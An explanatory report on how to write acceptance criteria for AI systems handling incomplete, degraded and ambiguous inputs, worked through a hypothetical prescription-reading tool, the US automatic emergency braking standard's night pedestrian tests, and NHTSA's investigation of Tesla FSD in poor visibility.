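# Incomplete, degraded and ambiguous inputs as an acceptance criterion for AI systems

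## What an acceptance criterion for bad inputs contains

An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition, fixed before testing, that a system must meet before anyone approves, buys or uses it. The criterion protects the buyer only in the conditions it covers. The US Defense Department gives the example of the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam partly because the acceptance tests did not require the ammunition that troops used in the field.

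AI systems' test scores come mostly from clean inputs, such as sharp images, complete records and requests with a single meaning. In daily use, cameras work at night, people leave form fields blank, and customers write ambiguous requests. The Department of Defense (2025) also warns, in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, that rapid configuration changes, among other factors, make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests to purchasing decisions. Buyers who care how a system handles bad inputs therefore have to include them in the acceptance criterion.

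### Incomplete, degraded and ambiguous inputs

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacy wants software that reads scanned prescription forms and enters the drug, dose and start date into its records.

An *incomplete input* lacks information that a correct answer needs. For example, a doctor may prescribe a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight but leave the weight box empty. No model can read a missing number, and a plausible guess is worse than no answer because the pharmacist may not notice that it is a guess. The model should ask for the weight, or pass the form to a person if nobody is available to ask. Both are forms of *abstention*, which means declining to answer, asking for more information or handing over to a person.

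A *degraded input* still contains its information, but darkness, noise, blur or compression has made it harder to recover. Here, a poor scanner has blurred the dose. If a careful pharmacist could still make out the dose, the software should read it correctly, because a system that abstained at every smudge would be useless. Once 5 mg and 50 mg look the same, the input is in effect incomplete and the software should abstain. *Severity* is the strength of the damage on a stated scale, such as lux for light, visibility range for fog, signal-to-noise ratio for sound or dots per inch for a scan.

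An *ambiguous input* supports more than one reasonable interpretation. Suppose the form is complete and legible, but the start date is written as "03/04", which is 3 April to a British reader and 4 March to an American one. The software should ask which date the doctor meant, or present both and let the pharmacist choose. If every form in that hospital puts the day first, the date is not ambiguous and asking about it is a nuisance, so whoever writes the criterion has to decide how much context the system should take into account.

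*Clean performance* is performance on inputs with none of these defects.

### The parts of a criterion

A criterion for bad inputs must state what the tester measures and under which conditions and severities, what threshold the system must reach, what evidence the seller must provide, and what happens if the system fails.

What to measure depends on which mistake is worse. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a video filter for children, which should block harmful videos even if it also blocks some harmless ones, with a shoplifter detector, where a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. For the pharmacy, a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong start date, so a single accuracy figure that counts both equally would be a poor choice.

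The criterion needs to state the conditions with the same care. Tamponi and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague, because a model may work on several kinds of data within one field and fail completely on data from another. They are writing about the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no numerical threshold.

For the structure of a precise claim they draw on Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, who treat robustness as a relation between four things. The *target* is whatever has to stay stable, usually performance. The *modifier* is whatever changes, such as the light. The *domain* is the range of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. Tamponi and colleagues reduce this to two questions, robustness "of what" and robustness "to what". In symbols, a target T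 is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d is the distance between the target as it ordinarily stands and the target once someone has set the modifier to the value m. Suppose the pharmacy's software reads 97% of doses correctly at 300 dots per inch. With a domain that runs from 300 down to 150 and a tolerance of three percentage points, it must read at least 94% at every resolution in that range.

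The "do" in the formula stands for an intervention, in which a tester changes the modifier and observes the target, for example by scanning the same forms at 300 and then at 150 dots per inch. If the tester instead compares sharp forms from one hospital with blurred forms from another, the handwriting and the mix of drugs also differ, so the tester cannot tell which difference changed the score. The words "for every m" rule out averaging, so good results at 300 dots per inch cannot make up for bad ones at 150. A buyer can enforce this with a *per-condition floor*, a minimum performance that the system must reach in each condition.

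The formula also lacks a minimum performance level, which a buyer needs. It limits only the change in performance. With a tolerance of three percentage points, a form reader that scores 80% on sharp forms and 79% on blurred ones passes, while one that scores 98% and 93% fails, although it is better on both. Freiesleben and Grote presuppose a model that already works well under training conditions. A buyer cannot assume that, so the contract should set a minimum level as well as a maximum drop.

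| Part of the criterion | The pharmacy's version | Freiesleben and Grote's term |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester measures | Share of doses read correctly | Target |
| Conditions and severities | Scan resolution, 300 down to 150 dots per inch | Modifier and domain |
| Threshold | At most 3 points below clean performance, and at least 92% at each resolution | Tolerance, for the drop; none for the minimum level |
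| Evidence | Results on forms from the hospital's own scanners | None |
| Consequence of failure | No purchase, or purchase for sharper scans only | None |

The tolerance should be stricter when errors do more harm. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much stricter tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Their analysis has no counterpart to evidence and consequences because it defines a property, while a criterion is also used to decide whether to accept a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts a definition of validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. *Measure*, the part of NIST's voluntary guidance that covers testing, calls for performance to be demonstrated in conditions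 similar to those of deployment. It advises organisations to test regularly in "non-optimized conditions" and to document every difference between the test setting and the place of use. In the case of the rifle, this documentation would have recorded the difference in ammunition.

The guidance is part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is now revising. The White House has asked it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not to change the advice on test conditions. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

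The US Air Force's traditional procedure is a useful model for handling failure. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a master plan sets out the thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points, and a system that fails its operational test goes back to the engineers' stage of testing. A civilian buyer also has milder options, such as accepting the system for a narrower range of conditions. Because AI software changes often, the criterion should also state which updates cancel the acceptance and require a new test.

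### Which conditions belong in it

The *operating envelope* is the stated range of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. For driving systems, it is usually called the operational design domain. The envelope is a commitment, but what the model can actually do depends heavily on its *training distribution*, the mix of inputs it learned from and how often each occurred. The *operational profile* is how often each condition occurs in real use. These three can differ a good deal. For example, a seller may promise a hospital that its system handles scans down to 150 dots per inch, have trained the model almost entirely on scans at 300, and not know that a third of the hospital's forms come from one old machine. Someone has to collect a few weeks of real forms to find that out.

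*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and its training distribution. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays, where different room lighting, a new camera or a change in the patients can each cause a shift. Shifts can also happen over time. A model might have learned in 2020 to predict infection from a dry cough and a lost sense of smell, but these symptoms were less common with the variants circulating in 2022.

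The standard way of testing a model cannot reveal such a shift. Developers split one dataset at random into parts for training, tuning and final testing. The test part then has the same mix of conditions as the training part, so the score estimates the error only for inputs with that mix. A model can even score well for the wrong reason. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the example of an image model that has learned to predict "cow" from grass, which works as long as the cows in the test pictures also stand in meadows.

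No list of conditions will be complete, because deployed models are certain, according to the National Academies, to meet operating conditions absent from their training data. A criterion should therefore also require a test of *degradation detection*, a system's ability to recognise that its input has become too poor to rely on, and specify how the system must respond. The responses NIST lists include warning users that the system is outside its validity limits, requesting human review, and logging the input. Without degradation detection, a narrow envelope gives little protection, because the software will keep reading forms from the old scanner and entering doses as usual.

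### Coverage and selective risk

Once a system may abstain, a single accuracy figure no longer describes it. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which it gives an answer instead of abstaining. *Selective risk* is the number of errors divided by the number of inputs answered. (Software testers also use "coverage" for how much of a program or a neural network their tests exercise, which is a different thing.)

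Suppose 1,000 forms reach the pharmacy's software, 800 of them clean and 200 blurred.

| Forms | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clean | 800 | 8 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 200 blurred | 100 | 20 | 50% | 20.0% |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 28 | 90% | 3.1% |

One in five answers on blurred forms is wrong, even though the overall selective risk is only 3.1%. The seller can lower the risk by making the software more cautious. If it answers only 20 of the blurred forms and gets one wrong, the overall risk falls to 9 in 820, or 1.1%, but coverage falls to 82% and the pharmacist has to read 180 forms by hand instead of 100. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong dose could do and how many pharmacists are on duty.

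A limit on selective risk alone is easy to satisfy, because software that answers only the ten clearest forms out of 1,000, all correctly, has a selective risk of zero but saves almost no work. The criterion also needs a minimum coverage, set separately for each kind of input. The pharmacy wants an answer on a legible form, but if the form lacks the weight, any dose the software enters is a guess, so the right coverage is zero.

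The operational profile also affects these figures. If half of the 1,000 forms were blurred and the software handled each kind as before, it would answer 750 forms and get 55 wrong, so coverage would drop to 75% and selective risk would rise to 7.3%. An overall figure means little unless the seller also states the mix of inputs behind it. Testers also need enough forms of each kind for the percentages to be reliable, but how many is a separate statistical question.

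### When nobody knows the right answer

All these figures depend on the tester knowing which answers are wrong, which is often doubtful for bad inputs. In a technical report on testing AI-based systems, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) define a *test oracle* as the source of information, such as a specification, a similar program or a human expert, that determines whether a test has passed or failed. They call the difficulty of determining this for a given input the *test oracle problem* and treat it as the main challenge in testing AI.

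Bad inputs make the problem worse because the damage that misleads the software also misleads the expert. A pharmacist who cannot tell 5 mg from 50 mg on a blurred form cannot mark the software's reading right or wrong.

One way round this is to blur a clean form whose dose is known. ISO/IEC describe a general version called *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester takes an earlier output of the system and works out how a given change to the input should affect it. A slight blur should leave the dose unchanged. The method needs no expert, but on its own it checks only consistency, so software that misreads the sharp and blurred forms in the same way passes. It also stops working when the blur is so severe that the dose is illegible and the system should abstain. A person still has to decide where that point lies. Artificial blur also may not resemble the degradation the old scanner produces.

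Testers can instead compare the software with a second, independently built system, which ISO/IEC call a *pseudo-oracle*. Agreement between the two systems is weak evidence if the same smudge misleads both. The best oracle is usually a separate record of the truth, which testers can get here by phoning the doctor who wrote the prescription. Phoning is slow and expensive, and may be impossible for old forms.

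The correct response is easier to define for incomplete inputs. A tester who deletes the weight from a complete form knows that the software should ask for it. For ambiguous inputs, the tester has to specify a set of acceptable readings instead of a single answer, and disagreement among experts is useful information. If two pharmacists read "03/04" differently, the software should ask before choosing a date.

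It is better to keep forms the experts cannot agree on and count abstention as the correct response to them. Throwing them out removes the worst inputs from the test, so the score covers only the bad forms that people could still read.

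## Automatic braking for pedestrians in the dark: a US vehicle standard

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver has not. At night it has to work from a degraded camera image, in which a pedestrian still appears but is darker and stands out less from the road.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has made performance on this degraded input a condition of selling a new car. Its May 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which covers cars, vans and pickups with a gross weight rating of up to 4,536 kg. Manufacturers have to certify that every vehicle they sell complies. The rule gave them until September 2029, but NHTSA now proposes to postpone that deadline.

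### What a car has to do

In the pedestrian tests, the car drives towards a dummy on a track. The tests combine six situations with up to three kinds of light.

| Pedestrian dummy | Car's speed (km/h) | Dummy's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right, in line with a point a quarter of the way across the car's front | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight |
| Crosses from the right, in line with the middle of the car | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight, lower beams, upper beams |
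| Crosses from the left | 10–60 | 8 | Daylight |
| Crosses from the right, from behind other vehicles | 10–50 | 5 | Daylight |
| Stands in the car's path | 10–55 | 0 | Daylight, lower beams, upper beams |
| Walks along the car's path | 10–65 | 5 | Daylight, lower beams, upper beams |

This makes twelve test conditions, six of them in the dark. In the dark tests, ambient light must not exceed 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, so the headlights supply nearly all the light on the dummy.

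The car must not touch the dummy in any of the twelve conditions. The standard therefore sets a minimum for each condition but no limit on how far performance may drop between day and night, which a minimum this high makes unnecessary.

A car that braked at every shadow would never hit the test dummy, so the standard includes two tests for false activation. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers road trenches, and between two parked vehicles, and must not brake harder than a set limit in either case. These tests serve the same purpose as a minimum coverage for the pharmacy's form reader, but they include only a small sample of the harmless things on a road. Car dealers told NHTSA that false braking is a significant source of complaints, and that only 59% of respondents to a Consumer Reports survey were satisfied with their automatic braking.

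Above the tested speeds, the system must still brake for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h and for vehicles at up to 145 km/h, but NHTSA sets no minimum speed reduction.

The standard also requires a limited form of degradation detection. The car must monitor its braking system continuously and light a warning lamp if a malfunction, including a sensor obstruction, takes performance below the required level. NHTSA ties this lamp to the car's condition, not its surroundings. Tesla's driver assistance raises the question of whether a car should also warn its driver of poor visibility.

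### Why darkness, and why not rain

NHTSA chose to test in the dark because that is when most pedestrian deaths on US roads occur. In 2019, light vehicles killed 4,069 pedestrians in frontal collisions, 3,131 of them (77%) in the dark. But 54% of the pedestrians injured in such collisions were hit in daylight. A test based on injuries would have focused mostly on daylight, so whether deaths or injuries are counted largely determines which conditions look important.

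Evidence from real crashes also suggests that automatic braking for pedestrians works less well in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, estimated in 2022 that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%, but it found no reduction at night on roads without street lighting.

The tests in the dark represent only unlit roads. Slightly more of the pedestrians who died in the dark were on lit roads (1,621) than on unlit ones (1,464). A camera that works on an unlit track will probably also work under street lamps, but the standard has no test for this.

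The tests take place in dry, clear weather, so they do not cover rain, fog or smoke. NHTSA's 2023 proposal would have required the braking system to function in all environments, partly because the agency worried about "brittleness", meaning systems that work on the test track and fail elsewhere. Manufacturers objected to being required to perform in unspecified conditions. NHTSA conceded the point because it could not clearly list the conditions in which automatic braking becomes unsafe, and the final rule requires the system to work only in the conditions of the track tests. A car whose automatic braking does nothing in heavy rain can therefore still comply.

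It is hard to say how much this omission matters for pedestrians. Of fatal rear-end crashes, 72% happened in clear weather and 14% under cloud, which leaves at most 14% for rain, snow, fog and all other conditions, but pedestrian deaths may follow a different pattern. The standard also has no tests with cyclists or people in wheelchairs, although several safety groups asked for such tests.

### Six cars in three kinds of light

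In 2023 NHTSA ran the proposed pedestrian tests on six new models. The table gives the highest speed, in km/h, at which each car avoided the dummy in the three situations that include darkness.

| Situation and light | Toyota Corolla Hybrid | Mazda CX-90 | BMW iX | Ford F-150 Lightning | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Nissan Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, daylight | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
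| Crossing, lower beams | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Crossing, upper beams | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Standing, daylight | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Standing, lower beams | 55 | 55 | 55 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Standing, upper beams | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Walking along, daylight | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| Walking along, lower beams | 65 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | None |
| Walking along, upper beams | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 60 | None |

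The standing pedestrian test gives the clearest comparison. In daylight all six cars avoided the dummy at speeds up to 55 km/h, the top of the range, so those results alone would have given a buyer no reason to prefer one car to another. On lower beams the Pathfinder avoided it only up to 20 km/h and the F-150 Lightning up to 30. At a deceleration of 0.7 g, which NHTSA uses in its calculations, a car needs about 17 m to stop from 55 km/h but only a little over 2 m from 20 km/h. The Pathfinder therefore either recognised the dummy very late on lower beams or did not recognise it at all.

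With upper beams, all six cars were back at 55 km/h. Only the lighting had changed, which suggests that the cars' brakes were adequate but too little light had reached the pedestrian. A test on upper beams alone would have hidden the problem, and drivers use lower beams whenever there is oncoming traffic.

High beams did not always help. When the dummy walked along the car's path in the dark, the Pathfinder hit it at every speed tested, with either low or high beams. In daylight, the car had avoided the dummy at speeds of up to 50 km/h.

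Only the Corolla avoided the dummy at every tested speed in all twelve conditions. The table lists the highest speed at which each car avoided the dummy, which somewhat overstates the other cars' performance because they may have hit it at lower speeds. Some hit it at 10 km/h and then avoided it at much higher speeds. The standard covers the whole range of speeds, so a car with a 55 in the table could still fail.

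### A vehicle ahead

Darkness made much less difference when the obstacle was a stopped vehicle. The Corolla avoided it at every speed up to 80 km/h, day and night. The CX-90 avoided it at speeds up to 60 km/h, day and night. In the 70 km/h tests, the CX-90 hit the target at 21 to 22 km/h in daylight and 21 to 27 km/h in the dark. NHTSA describes the day and night results as identical or nearly identical for four of the six cars.

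The F-150 Lightning, which is not one of those four, hit the target in three of five runs at 60 km/h in daylight, with impact speeds of 11 to 17 km/h. In the dark, it hit the target in all three runs, at 23 to 25 km/h.

Radar can pick out a car, a large metal object, in any light, which probably explains most of the difference between the two kinds of target. Fewer fatal rear-end crashes also happened in the dark (43%) than in daylight (51%). NHTSA requires the vehicle-ahead tests in daylight only. For most of the cars it tested, this misses little, but the F-150 Lightning's results show that daylight tests can miss a problem in the dark. A claim such as "works in the dark" could be true of a car's braking for vehicles but not for pedestrians.

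### The dispute over zero contact

Carmakers mostly supported automatic braking but opposed the zero-contact threshold. They argued that guaranteeing zero contact at the higher test speeds requires earlier braking, which causes more false alarms and more interventions when the driver could still have steered around the obstacle. Many preferred a hybrid rule that would require cars to avoid collisions at lower speeds but only to slow down at higher ones.

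Several carmakers and suppliers pointed to UN Regulation 152, the international rule on automatic braking, as a model. It defines an automatic braking system as one that brakes "with the purpose of avoiding or mitigating a collision". NHTSA's definition also includes mitigation, but a vehicle passes the agency's track tests only if it avoids a collision.

NHTSA's defense of the requirement that systems operate at up to 145 km/h also provides a good argument for counting mitigation. In its example, a car travelling at 145 km/h starts braking at 0.7 g only 37 m from a stopped vehicle. The car still hits the vehicle, at about 119 km/h, but the risk of a death falls from almost 20% to 6.8%. If slowing a car before impact helps that much at 145 km/h, it has some value at 80 km/h too, but manufacturers get no credit for it in a test that records only whether the car makes contact.

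Supporters of zero contact, who included safety groups, the insurers' institute and some sensor makers, replied that test track conditions are close to ideal. On a real road the surface may be wet and the pedestrian may wear black, so a car that only just passes on the track has no margin left. They also argued that collisions with the test equipment make the tests slower, more expensive and harder to repeat. The first argument seems more important for bad inputs. Because the standard leaves out rain and fog, it protects against them only indirectly, through a strict threshold in clear weather.

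After the final rule, the carmakers' trade association and others petitioned NHTSA to relax it by allowing contact at up to 10 km/h and by letting a car pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five runs out of seven. They noted that the US standard for ordinary brakes already allows several attempts at some of its tests. The association also argued that NHTSA had too little evidence that the requirement was practicable. Only one car had avoided contact at every speed and in every situation, though not on every run. In separate NHTSA research on three vehicles, the moment the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 80 km/h a car travels more than 3 m in that time.

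NHTSA (2024) refused both requests. It argued that Congress allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, so a standard can be practicable before any car on sale fully meets it. The car that performed best in its tests also cost less than the average new car, and its maker had not designed it for these requirements. NHTSA also cited the insurers' institute, which had tested cars against a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided a collision on every run rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models. NHTSA considers variation between cars of the same model the manufacturer's responsibility, since every car sold has to comply.

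The institute's figures show fast progress in braking for a vehicle ahead, which was always easier in the dark than braking for pedestrians. They are weak evidence that pedestrian braking with lower beams would improve at the same rate.

The two relaxations would also allow very different faults, as NHTSA's vehicle-ahead tests illustrate. In the hardest test, the Corolla was following 12 m behind another vehicle at 80 km/h when that vehicle braked sharply. The Corolla hit it in three runs out of five, at 2.5 to 5.1 km/h. It would have passed all five runs under the 10 km/h allowance but failed under the five-of-seven rule, which allows only two contacts.

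The BMW iX had the opposite problem. Approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, it avoided contact three times and twice hit the target at about 40 km/h, as if it had not braked. It would fail even with an allowance for gentle contact, but it would have passed under the five-of-seven rule if it had avoided contact in two more runs. With its regenerative braking at the strongest setting, the same car avoided contact in every run up to 80 km/h. For anyone standing in front of the car, the BMW's fault is far worse than the Corolla's. The allowance for gentle contact is therefore easier to defend than the five-of-seven rule.

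### What a repeat-run rule lets through

Suppose a car avoids contact with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. It passes a single run with probability p. The probability that it passes under the five-of-seven rule is the chance of five, six or seven clean runs:

P = 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

A car that hits the pedestrian in 10% of encounters still has about a 97% chance of passing (0.124 + 0.372 + 0.478).

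However, a car has to pass in many conditions, so its probability of passing them all is the product of the probabilities for each. The last two columns of the next table are calculated for one speed in each of the twelve pedestrian conditions, with the same p throughout.

| Chance of avoiding contact on each run | Passes one condition, single run | Passes one condition, five of seven | Passes all twelve, single runs | Passes all twelve, five of seven |
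|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 85% | 7% | 15% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 28% | 73% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.6% | 54% | 96% |
| 99% | 99% | More than 99.9% | 89% | More than 99.9% |

A car that avoids contact 90% of the time would fail about seven times in ten with a single run in each condition, but only about three times in ten under the five-of-seven rule. The manufacturers also have a point, because single runs would fail about one in nine cars that avoid contact 99% of the time. A car needs to avoid contact about 99.6% of the time in each condition to have a 95% chance of passing twelve single runs.

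In practice the standard is stricter than a single-run test, because it does not cap the number of runs and contact in any of them counts as a failure. If NHTSA ran each condition seven times and accepted no contact, a car that avoids contact in 90% of runs would pass one condition 48% of the time and all twelve almost never. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many runs the agency makes, which a manufacturer cannot know when it designs the car.

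These figures assume that the conditions are independent, which is unlikely. A camera that performs poorly on lower beams will do so whether the pedestrian is standing or walking, so failures cluster, and a car's real chance of passing all twelve is usually higher than the multiplied figure.

Repeat runs also do not help a car that fails every time. If the Pathfinder cannot detect a pedestrian walking ahead of it in the dark, it fails under either rule. The choice of rule matters for cars that fail occasionally, and even seven runs without a failure are weak evidence that a car is not one of them. The emergency-call example later works through how many runs a tester needs to detect a rare failure.

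### A later deadline

In January 2025, soon after NHTSA rejected the petitions, the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. Three days later the incoming Trump administration ordered a freeze on new regulations. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court then put the case on hold at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026. The government had told the court in March that it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years to comply.

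NHTSA published that proposal on 24 November 2026. It would move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says part of the reason is that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator. Two years earlier, the agency had cited rapid progress as proof that the 2029 deadline was practicable.

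Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that the industry had more than five years to prepare. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most carmakers fitted these systems under a 2016 voluntary agreement that covered only low-speed braking for vehicles ahead. A car can therefore be among the 90% and still fail to brake for pedestrians in the dark.

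The group has a stronger case on timing. If the trouble is confined to high speeds and low light, NHTSA could postpone those tests alone and keep the 2029 deadline for the rest. Its 2023 proposal staggered the deadlines in this way, with an extra year for the dark pedestrian tests. The agency dropped that only because the final rule gave manufacturers five years for everything. A single later date also postpones the daylight requirements, and all six cars came close to meeting several of those in 2023.

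Buyers have little official information about how a car model brakes for pedestrians at night. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its new-car ratings from the 2026 model year, but postponed this by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

The new proposal would also create a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions. Manufacturers asked for one in 2024, but NHTSA replied that the requirement was clear enough without it. The agency is accepting comments for 60 days, including on false braking and whether the core requirements are practicable, so the zero-contact threshold may change. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule.

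## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust: detecting that the cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It relies entirely on cameras, so sun glare, fog and airborne dust can badly degrade its images. The US braking standard requires a warning lamp for an obstructed sensor, but in glare or fog the camera may be clean and working properly. Since 2024 NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough and warns the driver in time.

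### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Four of these reports described Teslas that crashed after entering an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. On 17 October 2024 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

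On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The new opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It also narrows the alleged defect to a failure of FSD's degradation detection system, in reduced visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

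Under the first wording, driving badly in fog could itself be the defect, whereas under the second, a car that cannot drive in fog is acceptable if it recognises the fog and hands control to the driver in time. Detecting degradation thus becomes a separate requirement that needs its own tests. Because of the word "and", software that logs the fog without telling the driver also fails.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) limits the investigation to poor visibility conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, since the car has wipers and headlights.

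### Cameras without radar

Tesla's cars used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began to switch to cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He said that the cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduced" the signal-to-noise ratio, and that humans also drive with their eyes. The first reason is serious. If a radar echo from a bridge suggests an obstacle but the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose between the two, and the car brakes for nothing if it chooses wrongly.

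The comparison with humans is less convincing because a competent driver who cannot see slows down, and a camera system needs a way to detect when it should do the same. Tesla developed its degradation detection system during the switch and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

Detecting that the cameras cannot see is difficult because the software has to judge from a picture what the picture fails to show. An empty road in light fog can look much like a road on which thicker fog hides a stopped lorry. Radar could have provided an independent check, since an echo from an object the camera does not show is a sign that the camera has a problem. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and readers can infer little from its title about what Tesla's engineers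 concluded.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

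On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare, according to NHTSA's closing notice of the same title (2026). The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. If so, the claim is plausible where the sensor captured detail that processing then washed out. It would not help where the sun has overwhelmed the sensor, and in fog or dust much of the light from an obstacle never reaches the camera.

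Tesla can also argue that the driver is a safeguard. It states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and anyone behind the wheel can see fog through the windscreen. But the driver cannot see how well the cameras are working in it, and Tesla's advertising makes this harder to judge. The company has claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk has claimed that it "can operate in all conditions". Both statements imply that FSD has no visibility limit, so a driver who believes them has no reason to take over in fog before a warning comes. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each statement is accurate.

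### What nine crashes can prove

In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This is good evidence that the failure can happen, but little evidence of how often it does. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would not give a failure rate, partly because the 3.2 million include every US Tesla on which anyone has ever activated FSD, however briefly. Crash reports also leave out the times when FSD detected fog, warned the driver and no crash followed. To estimate a rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD meets fog or glare and how often it warns in time. To compare FSD with human drivers, it would also need their crash rate in the same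 conditions.

The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The engineering analysis will also examine six recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA is separately auditing late reports. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) refers to numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they occurred.

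A tester can create fog or glare on a track and measure what the car does. A buyer or regulator should not wait for crash data, because the failure is rare per kilometre, hard to recognise afterwards and sometimes fatal.

### The information request as a test specification

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, several of which resemble a specification for an acceptance test with degraded camera input. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far FSD can see in four conditions and how long each step takes between the cameras being obscured and the driver being handed control.

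| What NHTSA asks for | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|
| Maximum detection distance in clear light, fog, smoke and glare | How far away the system registers that something is there |
| Maximum classification distance in the same four conditions | How far away it recognises what the object is |
| Accuracy of relative speed in the same four conditions | Whether it can tell a stopped vehicle from a slow one |
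| Time from an obscurity coming into view to its recognition | Delay in detecting the degradation |
| Time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | Delay in deciding |
| Time from first detection to any alert | Delay in warning the driver |
| Time from alert to disengagement | How long the driver has before the system lets go |
| Braking, slowing or steering at or before disengagement | What the car does to protect the driver meanwhile |

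Detection and classification need separate figures. In fog, a camera might register a dark shape at 120 m but recognise it as a stopped car only at 70 m. If the software brakes only for objects it has recognised, the car has at most 70 m in which to stop.

NHTSA also asks how severe the conditions were when Tesla obtained each figure, measured for example by the visibility range or the density of the fog. Without this, "works in fog" could refer to a light haze. In another request, NHTSA asks which conditions FSD cannot recognise at all. For a buyer, this may be the most useful answer, because FSD will not warn the driver in those conditions.

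The list has gaps as a specification. It contains no thresholds because NHTSA is gathering evidence and has not set a standard. The distances cover smoke but not airborne dust, although dust is one of the conditions that prompted the investigation. NHTSA also does not specify what object the system should detect, although darkness affected braking for pedestrians much more than for vehicles in the agency's own tests.

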